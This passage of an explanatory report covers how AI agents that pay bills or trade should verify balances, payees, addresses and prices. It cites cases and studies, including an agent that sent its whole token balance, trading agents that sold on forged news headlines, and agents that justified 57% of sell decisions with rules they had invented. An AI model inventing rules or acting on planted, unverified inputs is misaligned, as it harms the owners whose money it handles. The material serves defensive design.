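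That last check is necessary, but Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have passed it because the wallet did hold 52 million tokens. Software also has to test whether the agent meant to spend that amount.

### Available and pending money

A balance may include money that the agent cannot safely spend. Suppose an account shows $1,000, including a $400 deposit that has not cleared. The agent has also sent a $250 payment that the bank has not yet deducted. The agent can safely spend only $1,000 − $400 − $250 = $350.

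The agent needs to know which amounts its tool counts in the balance. If the tool has already deducted pending payments, subtracting them again will make the agent refuse payments it could afford. If the balance includes provisional credit, the agent may spend money that the bank later takes back. A tool should therefore return available and pending amounts as separate, labelled fields.

An agent's memory also has to preserve the distinction between tentative and settled information. *MemTX* (2026), a proposed design for agent memory, lists six common kinds of failure, one of which is treating a tentative entry as settled. For example, one agent might note that a customer's return is "expected", and a second agent might read the note and issue the refund. The design can hold back an action while the information behind it is still tentative.

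### Token identity and units

An agent needs to know which token it holds, as well as how much. Anyone can create a token on a blockchain and choose its name, so two tokens can have the same name. The reliable identifier is the address of the token's contract. Reports can also get names wrong by mistake. SolanaFloor's article, for example, spells the symbol of Lobstar Wilde's token both "$LOBSTAR" and "$LOBSTER". In Barton and colleagues' event, the software accepted only trades between approved tokens.

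Blockchains usually store token amounts as whole numbers, and each token has a setting for the number of decimal places. The amount a person reads is

amount = raw number ÷ 10^*d*,

where *d* is the number of decimal places. A raw number of 5,000,000 means 5 tokens if *d* is 6, but 50,000 tokens if *d* is 2. An agent that assumes the wrong setting will be wrong by a factor of 10,000 while every digit looks right. It should read *d* from the token's contract and leave the conversion to ordinary software.

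Language models are unreliable at preparing transactions. *StockBench* (2025), a test of trading agents, found that the agents sometimes miscalculated the number of shares to trade. Models that reasoned at length made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors in the format of their orders. *Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on turning written requests into Ethereum transactions. The researchers ran the results on a copy of the blockchain and compared the changes in balances with those of the real transactions, allowing a difference of less than 1%. They found that correctly formatted transactions often failed to produce the intended change.

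People make unit errors as well. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to pay out 620,000 won in prizes but entered the unit as bitcoin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Extends Probe into Bithumb's 'Ghost Coins' Until End of Month*. Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoin, but it credited customers with 620,000 in its internal ledger. It later paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, as Lee (2026) reported in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*. Checking the payout against the exchange's holdings, or the unit against the prize plan, would have caught the error.

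South Korea's Financial Services Commission now requires both comparisons. Under its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), exchanges must automatically block high-risk payouts whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, and a third party must cross-check the entry. Exchanges must also compare their ledgers with their wallets every five minutes and automatically halt transactions if the mismatch is large. Inspectors had found that three of the five main exchanges made this comparison once every 24 hours, which was too slow to catch an accidental payout in time.

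### Reconciling after every restart

Reconciling means comparing two accounts of the same money and explaining every difference. An agent should do this after each restart, before it makes any payment. It reads all its holdings from the record, compares them with the last balances it saved, and looks for a transaction that explains each change. Suppose the saved balance was 1,000 tokens and the record now shows 1,500. If the history contains one deposit of 500, that explains the difference. Without that deposit, the agent should hold its payments until it or a person finds the reason.

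Lobstar Wilde had no saved balance to compare, but it could have read the wallet when the new session began. It would have seen about 52 million tokens before making the purchase, so it could not have mistaken the whole balance for what it bought. pashpashpash lists checking the balance before and after a transaction as one of the precautions that protect users. Saving more notes would help less, because the agent can crash before saving them and the balance can change afterwards.

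Old conversations need particular care after a restart, because they show an agent what it used to do but not whether the same action still makes sense. In Barton and colleagues' tests, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with rules they had invented. After the developers removed rule-like wording, told the agents to treat earlier decisions as context, not precedent, and banned invented rules, the rate fell to 3%.

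A restart can also interrupt a payment. If the agent sent the instruction just before crashing, its notes may show the payment as unsent while the bank is already processing it. Reconciliation therefore has to cover pending payments as well as balances, or the agent may pay the same bill twice.

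## Confirming who will receive the money

An agent that knows exactly what it holds can still pay the wrong person. A bank transfer goes to the account number in the instruction, and a blockchain transfer goes to the address, whoever the agent meant to pay. Payee verification means checking that the account or address belongs to the intended recipient. Companies did this long before they had agents, mainly because of email fraud.

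### Business email compromise

In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a supplier or an executive, and asks for money by email. An agent that pays invoices is most exposed to changed-bank-details fraud, in which the criminal claims that a supplier has moved to a new bank and gives a new account number. The company often does owe the supplier the amount on the invoice, so an agent that compares the invoice with the purchase order may find that the goods and price match.

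The sender's address is weak evidence of who sent an email, because criminals also take over real mailboxes. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 of them in January 2026 for its *Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026). In the survey, 39% of organisations reported that fraudsters had intercepted genuine emails.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints that victims filed with its Internet Crime Complaint Center:

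| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

The 2025 losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total. CyberScoop reported that most of the money was sent by wire transfer. Victims linked just $30 million of the losses to AI, but they can report AI use only when they notice it.

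Business email compromise (BEC) affected 74% of organisations in 2025, up from 63% in 2024, according to Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) data reported in Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). The 74% figure includes failed attempts and does not measure losses. AFP's breakdown of attack types covers only organisations that experienced some payment fraud, which were 76% of the sample, so the share of all organisations affected by BEC may be lower.

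AFP found that 30% of organisations hit by payment fraud recovered more than three quarters of what they lost, while 20% recovered nothing. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. Those cases covered several types of fraud and were a small fraction of the year's complaints, so a typical victim shouldn't expect the same result.

### Calling back on a known number

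The standard defence is a callback. Before anyone uses the new bank details, an employee phones the supplier on a number the company already held. AFP found that 94% of organisations do this, and 63% rated it very effective, the highest share for any of the eight policies in its table. The ratings are finance staff's opinions, not measurements of how much fraud each policy prevented.

A callback is an independent check because the phone number comes from a different source from the email, and the call uses a different channel. It confirms that a person at the supplier's known number recognises the new account. According to the FBI, in August 2025 a couple buying a home wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone impersonating their lawyers. A call to the lawyers' usual number would probably have exposed the fraud. Luckily, the receiving bank still held the full amount when the FBI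 asked for a freeze.

A phone call to confirm bank details isn't an independent check if the phone number comes from the suspicious message. One company told AFP that its staff received new bank details by email and confirmed them by calling the number in that email. The company kept its money only by chance. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded another payment, the company sent a wire, but the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires and the money came back.

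An agent could easily make the same mistake of calling the number in the email, since that number is already in the text it is working from. To prevent this, its developer can keep suppliers' phone numbers in a file that the agent can read but not edit. A change of phone number then needs the same scrutiny as a change of account, because a fraudster could otherwise change the number first and answer the callback. An incoming call doesn't count as confirmation either. AFP describes fraudsters who phone companies posing as suppliers, and some who imitate executives' voices.

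New suppliers are harder to confirm because the company has no number on file to call. It has to get one from a source other than the invoice, such as a signed contract. Some companies also agree on a passcode with the other party and never put it in an email. AFP found that 42% of organisations use such codes for wire transfers.

### Second approvals and waiting periods

Many companies require two people to approve a new payee or a change of bank details. This shows that no employee or agent redirected the money alone. It protects less well against a good forgery, because both approvers may rely on the same document. In another case from AFP's survey, a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every approval step.

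The second approver needs different evidence from the first, such as the result of a callback. A second agent that reads the same mailbox adds little. In Tao and Yin's experiments, reviews similarly failed while the evidence stayed false. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?* (2026) recommends that an agent should never be able to approve an instruction it has acted on. This advice is sound, although Eftsure has a commercial interest in it because it sells payment verification.

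A waiting period after a payee's details change gives the company time to finish its other checks, though it does not itself verify the payee. The fraudster who sent the fake invoices also asked the company to change the supplier's bank account, and staff entered the new account before the treasury team could confirm it. Blocking payments to any changed account until someone had confirmed it would have given the team time to do so. AFP advises companies to allow more time before payments and to examine urgent ones closely.

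Waiting before paying a new account helps only if someone uses the time to check the change. Waiting also fails if the only notice of the change goes to a mailbox that the fraudster controls, so the company should notify the supplier by another route. A supplier who really has changed banks may get paid late, but a delay before payment usually does much less harm than one afterwards, when the fraudster can use the time to move the money. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately.

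### Small test payments

A company can also send a small amount first. If the payment goes through, the account exists and accepts money, but the company still doesn't know whether it belongs to the supplier or a thief.

Only the intended recipient can confirm that a test payment reached them. The article *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, by fintechpov, recommends that they do so through a separate channel that the payer already trusts. If no confirmation arrives, the agent should not send the rest. An email reply is poor confirmation because a fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox can write it. It would be better to send an odd amount, such as $1.37, and ask the supplier by phone how much arrived.

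A test also doesn't verify a later payment to a different destination. The agent should save the exact account details from the test and reuse them for the main payment. If it looks the details up again, it may find different ones. One cryptocurrency investor lost nearly $50 million this way in December 2025.

### Name-matching services

Banks traditionally processed transfers by account number without checking that the payee's name matched the account. Name-matching services check this before the money moves. Since 9 October 2025, banks and other payment firms in the eurozone have had to offer one called Verification of Payee for both ordinary and instant euro transfers. According to Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee*, the payer gives their bank the payee's name and account identifier, and the bank sends both to the payee's bank. The payee's bank then compares the name with the one it holds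 for the account.

Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers. The right-hand column below shows how an agent could respond to each.

| Answer | What it means | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account holder's | Continue, if the name came from a trusted file |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the payer sees the holder's real name | Compare the real name with the contract or supplier file |
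| No match | The name does not fit the account holder's | Hold the payment and call the supplier |
| Verification not possible | The bank could not make the comparison | Treat the payee as unchecked |

Banks have some freedom in how they compare names. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) gives differences in punctuation, word order, and company suffixes such as "GmbH" as examples of a close match. After a close match, the payer still decides whether to send the money. An agent should not copy the returned name into its request and try again, because the second request would produce a match without checking that the account belongs to the supplier the agent meant to pay.

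The UK's Confirmation of Payee, which the largest British banks introduced in 2020, works in much the same way. The payer enters a name, sort code and account number, and says whether the account is personal or business. The result is a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check is unavailable.

Failed matches are common. In Luxembourg, early results showed a match in 60% of cases, a close match in 19% and no match in 14%, while checking was not possible in the other 7%, according to *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* by ABBL, the country's banking association. ABBL says the figures largely depend on how accurately customers have recorded their payees' names. In France, 80% of 180 million checks in the first month gave a match or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

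Most of these mismatches must be innocent. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about 1 in 10,000 payment transactions. At Luxembourg's rate, 10,000 transfers would produce about 1,400 "no match" answers and include perhaps one fraudulent transfer. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and the Irish one also covers other types of payment. If an agent stops at every mismatch, people will have to review many honest payments and may start approving them without looking. Cleaning up the names in the supplier file first would prevent many of these false alarms.

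There is little evidence yet on whether the EU service reduces fraud. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million requests in the first five months and reports that a public survey confirmed practical benefits, but neither the request count nor the survey measures how much fraud was prevented. The Irish figures are also inconclusive, because the checks ran for less than three months of 2025. The UK has a longer record, but its banks changed other fraud controls in the same period, including the reimbursement rules, so the effect of name-matching is hard to isolate.

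Even a perfect match shows only that the name and the account belong together, not that the account holder is honest or that the payer owes them anything. A seller can open an account in their own name, take payment and never send the goods. A fraudster can also register a company with a suitable name, or claim in an email that the supplier now collects payments through someone else. The payer then enters that person's name and gets a match.

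An agent that checks whether a payee's name matches an account number has to get the two from different sources. If it copies both from a forged invoice, they may match because the forger chose both. The check has a good chance of exposing the fraud if the agent instead takes the name from a contract signed before the dispute over bank details arose.

Banks sometimes know more about an account than the name on it. The FBI reports that in April 2025, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had frozen that account a month earlier, after someone buying a property in Missouri sent it $1.3 million. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire. The city had no way to look up the account's history itself.

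### Lookalike addresses on a blockchain

A blockchain address has no verified name attached to it, and there is no bank that can check the recipient's name. On Ethereum and similar networks, an address is "0x" followed by 40 characters. Addresses are hard to remember, so people often copy them from their list of past transactions. Wallet software may also show only the first and last few characters of an address.

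In address poisoning, an attacker creates an address that begins and ends like one the victim has paid before, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history. Some of these entries look like payments the victim sent. An agent that searches its history for "the address we paid last month" can therefore find the attacker's address, even though it is reading the genuine blockchain.

Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, measured address poisoning on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain (BSC), a similar network with lower fees, from July 2022 to June 2024. They looked for payments in one of the main dollar-pegged tokens that were followed, usually within 20 minutes, by a suspicious transfer between the sender and a lookalike of the recipient's address. An address counted as a lookalike if at least its first three and last four characters matched the recipient's.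 On addresses that other researchers had labelled, the method found 97.2% of the lookalikes with no false alarms.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million | 270.1 million |
| Payments to attackers | 1,738 | 4,895 | 6,633 |
| Losses | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $83.8 million |
| Median loss | $2,160 | $85 | – |

On Ethereum, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, but a few caused very large losses, the biggest of which was $20 million. Victims were more likely to pick a lookalike address if it closely resembled the real one or appeared before competing lookalikes.

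The total is a lower bound because the researchers tracked only a few tokens. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 tokens over a later period, from November 2022 to May 2025, and counted 4,209 payments to attackers on Ethereum, worth about $166 million. Roughly $70 million of that came from one victim, who in May 2024 sent a small amount to the right address, possibly as a test, and about an hour later sent the main sum to a lookalike address.

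The same thing happened in December 2025, according to ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack*. An investor sent a test of 50 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, to the correct wallet. Minutes later the investor copied an address from the transaction history, which by then contained a lookalike, and sent 49,999,950 USDT to the lookalike instead of the tested address.

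Address poisoning attempts appear to have increased since an upgrade on 3 December 2025, after which Ethereum's fees fell. Etherscan, a website for viewing Ethereum transactions, reports in *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* that USDT transfers below one cent rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after. It notes that some tiny transfers are legitimate.

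### Taking addresses from a trusted list

The best defence is to keep a list of approved addresses and never take one from the transaction history. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest such a list for ordinary users, and Etherscan gives similar advice. Software should compare all 40 characters with the stored entry. Checking a few more characters at each end is not enough, because one group of attackers in the study produced addresses that matched 20 characters of the real ones.

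Software performs this check better than people do, provided that the agent's tools return full addresses. The agent can ask to pay "Landlord", and ordinary code can insert the stored address, so the language model never has to copy it. Copying errors are expensive even without an attacker. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 transfers, worth $5.5 million in total, that people had apparently sent to mistyped addresses.

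MetaMask's *Address poisoning scams* says the wallet now blocks a transfer with a warning if the destination closely resembles an address the user has paid before. The wallet also alerts users to addresses that are new to them. An agent that sends transactions through its own code may never receive these warnings, so its developer should have that code compare each destination with the addresses the agent has paid before.

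A list of recipient addresses is reliable only if its entries are correct, so someone has to confirm each new address with the recipient through a trusted channel, and the agent must not be able to add or edit entries. Readable names for addresses, which work rather like website names, make mistakes less likely, but Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that attackers can register similar names or take over expired ones.

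### The right address on the wrong chain

Even a correct address may not be enough to identify the recipient. The article by fintechpov gives the example of an agent that pays suppliers in USDC, another dollar-pegged token that exists on several blockchains. The agent takes the right address from its records but sends the money on the wrong chain, and the recipient can't access it. The article presents this as an illustration and names no company or sum.

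The payment passes every other control. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and the agent has permission to make payouts. A simulation correctly shows that the transfer will succeed. A review of the agent's output finds nothing wrong with its form, and the log records the mistake only after the payment can't be reversed.

Sending money to the right address on the wrong network matters most when the recipient uses an exchange, a custody firm or a smart contract. A contract that controls an address on Ethereum may not exist at the same address on Base, another blockchain. The owner of an ordinary personal wallet can often still access the money, because the same private key usually controls the same address on compatible networks. A similar problem arises if the agent sends a version of USDC that the recipient's systems don't support.

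Each entry in the trusted list should therefore contain the full address, the chain and the token, and the software should check every payment against all three. A small test payment would also catch the error, but only if the agent waited for the recipient to confirm it, because the blockchain would show the test as successful either way.

### What an agent can check alone

An agent can do much of the routine work, but it can't confirm on its own that a new account belongs to the right person. It needs evidence from the recipient or from a bank that knows the account holder.

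| Check | What the agent or its software can do | What needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | Notice the change, hold the payment and retrieve the stored number | A person at the supplier confirms the details |
| Second approval | Collect the evidence | Two people decide, using more than the invoice |
| Waiting period | Enforce the delay | The supplier or treasury staff use the time to object |
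| Test payment | Send it and save the exact destination | The recipient confirms the amount received |
| Name match | Request the check and act on the answer | The payee's bank compares the names |
| Address list | Compare the address, chain and token | A person confirms each new entry |

An agent with a voice tool could make the callback itself, but the check would still depend on the person who answers. It would be safer for separate software to record the result, so that a misled agent could not mark its own check as complete. Eftsure recommends keeping payee checks outside the agent and requiring separate confirmation for every new payee and every change of bank details, whoever or whatever made the request.

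This leaves the agent free to make most routine payments. Software can compare a supplier's account details with an entry that someone has already confirmed in a fraction of a second, and the agent can pay if they match. If one character differs, the agent should hold the payment until a person has spoken to the supplier. This applies even to small invoices, because later and larger payments will go to the same account.

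## Checking a price before trading on it

An agent that trades also has to judge whether the price is right, unlike one that pays a bill for a known amount. Even an accurate quote can be far from what the asset is worth. Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, sold for less than a tenth of their quoted value.

### What an oracle does

A smart contract cannot fetch prices from a website, so an oracle collects them from outside the blockchain, often from several exchanges, and writes them to it, where contracts can read them.

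A wrong price can cause losses in a lending protocol, which is a set of smart contracts that makes loans against collateral. A user might deposit tokens priced at $1,000 and borrow $700. If the oracle's price for the tokens falls too far, the protocol allows liquidation, in which anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral, usually at a discount. If the oracle's price is too high, the protocol lends more than it can recover, and if the price is too low, borrowers lose collateral even though their loans were sound.

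A financial agent usually reads prices through a tool, which may get them from an oracle, an exchange or a website. In each case, the price often comes from recent trades in one market, and those trades may have been small.

### How one purchase moves a price

On many blockchain exchanges, traders swap tokens with a pool that holds two kinds of token, rather than using a list of buyers and sellers. In a constant-product pool, the product of the two token amounts stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees.

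Take a pool that holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000,000 of token B. The quoted price of A is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 B, and the product is 1,000,000,000. A trader now buys A with 100,000 B:

- B in the pool: 1,000,000 + 100,000 = 1,100,000
- A in the pool: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 909.09
- New quoted price: 1,100,000 ÷ 909.09 ≈ 1,210 B

The purchase equalled 10% of the pool's B and raised the price by 21%, although nothing else about token A had changed. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would have raised the price only to about 1,020. A price from a thinly traded market is weak evidence of value because one person can move it with little money. An agent should check the size of the market along with the price.

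The agent's own trade moves the price too. The buyer in the example received about 90.9 A for 100,000 B, an average of 1,100 B each, although the quoted price was 1,000 B. An agent that budgets by multiplying the quoted price by the quantity will run short. It should request a quote for the full amount. A slippage limit can then cancel the trade if the price gets worse before the trade goes through.

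### Defences and what they cost

**Time-weighted averages.** A time-weighted average counts each price according to how long it lasted. Suppose the pool's price stays at 1,000 for 149 blocks and at 1,210 for one. The average over the 150 blocks is

(149 × 1,000 + 1,210) ÷ 150 ≈ 1,001.4.

Averaging almost removes the brief jump, but it also delays real changes. A 150-block average on Ethereum covers about 30 minutes. If the price drops from 1,000 to 800 and stays there, the average will still be 900 after 15 minutes. A lender that relies on it will overvalue the collateral, and an agent may buy at a price that looks like a bargain only because the average is out of date. Averaging also gives no lasting protection against a permanently wrong feed, since the average gradually moves to the wrong price.

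An agent can check a price by taking the median of quotes from several markets, which is the middle value when the prices are put in order. If three markets quote 1,000, 1,002 and 1,210, the median is 1,002, while the mean is about 1,071. One bad price can't move the median far, but the method works only if most of the markets are right, and a token that trades in only one place has no useful median. Using more sources also means more fees and more waiting. Comparing markets would have helped in October 2025, when the dollar-pegged token USDe briefly traded far below a dollar on the exchange Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. A program that used only Binance's price would have treated this as a collapse of USDe.

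An agent can refuse a price older than, say, ten minutes. The right limit depends on how the oracle publishes. Some oracles update only when the price has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. If a feed updates once an hour in a quiet market, an agent with a ten-minute limit will reject a good price for 50 minutes of every hour. A longer limit lets the agent trade but may also let it use a price from a feed that has stopped working.

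An agent can also use a deviation limit, rejecting any price that differs too much from the last accepted price or from a second source. This catches large errors well, but it can also reject correct prices during a real crash, when an owner may most want to sell. If the agent compares each new price only with the last one it accepted, it may keep rejecting the correct price indefinitely, so it needs another source or a person to confirm that the market has moved.

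When sources disagree, the agent can stop trading until they agree again. This avoids acting on a bad price, but the agent may miss good trades, and a loan may need more collateral before the pause ends. Someone might also be able to block the agent by disrupting just one of its sources.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Its oracle averaged the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, across three exchanges. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, alleges that Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of MNGO on all three exchanges in under half an hour on 11 October 2022. The price on Mango rose from about $0.04 to $0.54. Eisenberg then used a position whose value depended on that price as collateral and withdrew $114 million from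 the platform, nearly everything it had available to lend. MNGO soon fell to about $0.02, leaving the loans with far too little collateral.

Using three exchanges didn't protect Mango because the purchases raised the price on all three. The prices peaked at about $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91, according to the complaint. Even the median, $0.45, was eleven times the usual price. Averaging over time would have helped less than in the pool example because the purchases went on for many minutes.

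A deviation limit would have worked better. MNGO had traded at around $0.04 for the previous ten days, so even a limit that allowed the price to double would have rejected $0.54. Pausing when the price sources diverged would also have worked, since the highest of the three peaks was seven times the lowest. Trading volume was also a warning sign. The CFTC says Eisenberg bought more than a million MNGO on one exchange in about 20 minutes, while average volume had been about 120,000 an hour. A cap on borrowing against such a thinly traded token would have limited the loss even if every price check had failed.

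The courts have not settled whether the scheme was a crime. Eisenberg called it a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned that Mango had no terms of service and found no evidence that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about the collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

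Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the word "borrow" itself implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also compared Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans.

The judge's ruling did not approve everything that a platform's code allows. Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025) points out that the court judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules. Still, an agent's owner can't count on a court to treat a pushed-up price as a false statement. The trades behind the price were real and the oracle reported them, so nobody had spoofed the displayed state in the sense used here, but it was still a bad basis for a loan.

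### Wrong prices without an attacker

Nobody manipulated the market in the Moonwell case. Moonwell is a lending protocol that accepts cbETH, a token that represents ETH held by the company Coinbase. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell changed how it read prices on two blockchains. One of the new settings contained a mistake, which Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) explains. To price cbETH in dollars, the feed should have made this calculation:

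price of cbETH in dollars = cbETH's value in ETH × price of ETH in dollars.

Moonwell didn't multiply cbETH's price in ETH by the dollar price of ETH. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, so Moonwell valued it at $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. Loans with plenty of collateral appeared to have almost none. Automated traders repaid small debts and took about 1,096 cbETH in return, leaving Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt (loans without enough collateral behind them).

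The price was new, so an age limit would have accepted it. A deviation limit would have rejected it because it implied a fall of more than 99.9%. A comparison with any exchange that quoted cbETH in dollars would also have rejected it. The mistake was a unit error, like the confusion between won and bitcoin at Bithumb, and an "ETH" label next to the 1.12 might have exposed it before launch.

People spotted the error within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, but losses continued because correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Such delays protect users from hasty or malicious changes, so a protocol shouldn't simply remove them. It can instead let someone pause a market immediately without letting them set a new price. Moonwell had reason to prepare for this, since an earlier pricing error in November 2025 had left it with almost $3.7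 million in bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

A protective limit can itself cause losses. In March 2026, the lending protocol Aave priced wstETH, another token that represents ETH, about 2.85% too low. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, traces the error to the oracle that caps the token's price. The cap depended on a saved exchange rate and its timestamp, and the two did not match. Many borrowers had taken large loans against their tokens, so the small error triggered about $26 million in liquidations.

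Most deviation limits would let a 2.85% error through, because ordinary prices move that much in a day. A tighter limit makes sense for a token like wstETH, whose value in ETH changes slowly and predictably. The owner of a trading agent should therefore set a separate limit for each asset and test each limit as carefully as the price feed.

### How trading agents respond to manipulated inputs

Trading agents also act on news about an asset. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 trading agents from academic papers, then tested how language models react to forged news. It also studied what happens to prices when many agents believe the same false report. Unlike *TradeTrap*, it did not falsify price feeds.

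None of the 15 papers describes an agent that both records where its information came from and requires a second source before it acts. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, and none of it could place orders. A company that deployed one of these designs would have to add its own connection to a broker, and could add the missing limits there.

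The researchers then gave three models, GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash, a position of 300 shares and a series of market snapshots. Some snapshots included an unsourced headline saying regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold whenever the headline appeared, and Luna sold in 77% of those cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all the shares.

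All three models also sold everything after reading a version of a real hoax, a fake press release that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions involving two other hoaxes, a tweet from a hacked Associated Press account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The reason it usually gave was that the report needed confirmation.

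A test that uses a famous hoax may measure whether a model remembers that hoax rather than whether it would check a new one. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the Associated Press tweet kept its original wording, which named Barack Obama. Most of its replies in the other decisions mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions.

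To see the effect on prices, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for a share worth $100 and added up to 800 agents that traded as the models had. The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, because the agents sold everything within about four minutes. The table shows the average maximum fall in price with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek had. In the two right-hand columns, a large seller started the fall, and there was no false news.

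| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sell-off | Larger sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic trading freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source worked perfectly against the headline because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. When the check failed for half the agents, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only the source's name would do worse, since some of the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account or a respected press-release service. Requiring a second news source didn't help when the agents were reacting to the price itself.

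The automatic freeze was the most useful single control across the three situations. It stopped new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the model. It also stopped some harmless trading. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The loss limits in the table stop an agent from trading after it has lost 3%. When agents instead had to sell at that point, 400 of 450 shocks turned into a fall of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limit. Having agents decide every minute instead of every four also deepened the larger sell-off, to 35.9%.

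These results come from a simulation with a fixed true value, which no real market has, and each agent sold its shares in a single order. When agents acted on schedules of different lengths, 400 agents crashed the price after the headline in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The number of agents needed for a crash is therefore uncertain. The experiment shows that a fresh, accurate price from a real exchange may reflect little more than other agents' reactions to the same false report, so an agent that treats a falling price as confirmation of bad news may be counting the same evidence twice.

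### What carries over from smart contracts to agents

An agent's software can compute a median or reject an old price as well as a smart contract can. But the two differ in how reliably they run these checks, how much they know about the price and how long they take to act.

A smart contract applies its checks every time because they are part of the code that makes the trade. Agents often skip optional checks, as the experiments with verification tools showed, so price limits belong in ordinary software that can reject the agent's order.

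Financial rules already require something similar for conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena cite a US rule that requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and an EU rule that requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. Neither safeguard depends on the trading program recognising its own mistake.

A contract that reads an oracle can usually get the price and its publication time as separate numbers, but a tool may give an agent only a sentence such as "ETH is trading at 1,960", with no time, currency or market. Without the time, software can't check whether the price is too old. The tool should return the price, currency, exact asset, source and time as separate fields, and the software should reject the price if any field is missing. The agent also needs to know where each tool gets its prices, because three tools that read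 the same feed amount to one source.

The delay between reading a price and trading on it is a bigger problem for agents than for smart contracts, which can do both in a single transaction. TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, according to Wang and Saxena. If its software accepts prices up to one minute old, a price may pass the check when the agent begins to reason but be five minutes old when it places the order. The software therefore has to check the price's age again at that point.

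Agents have one advantage over a lending protocol, which must value all its users' loans continuously. When a protocol pauses, some users may be unable to repay or withdraw. An agent that is only looking for a good purchase can skip the trade, and usually loses only an opportunity. It can also look for a reason behind an odd price, such as a share split that halved the price and doubled the number of shares. An agent with a loan of its own has less freedom, because a pause may leave it unable to add collateral before liquidation. Its owner should decide in advance what it may do while prices are in doubt. For example, the owner could let it repay debt from cash it already holds but not sell anything to raise more.

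## Checking that the screen matches the transaction

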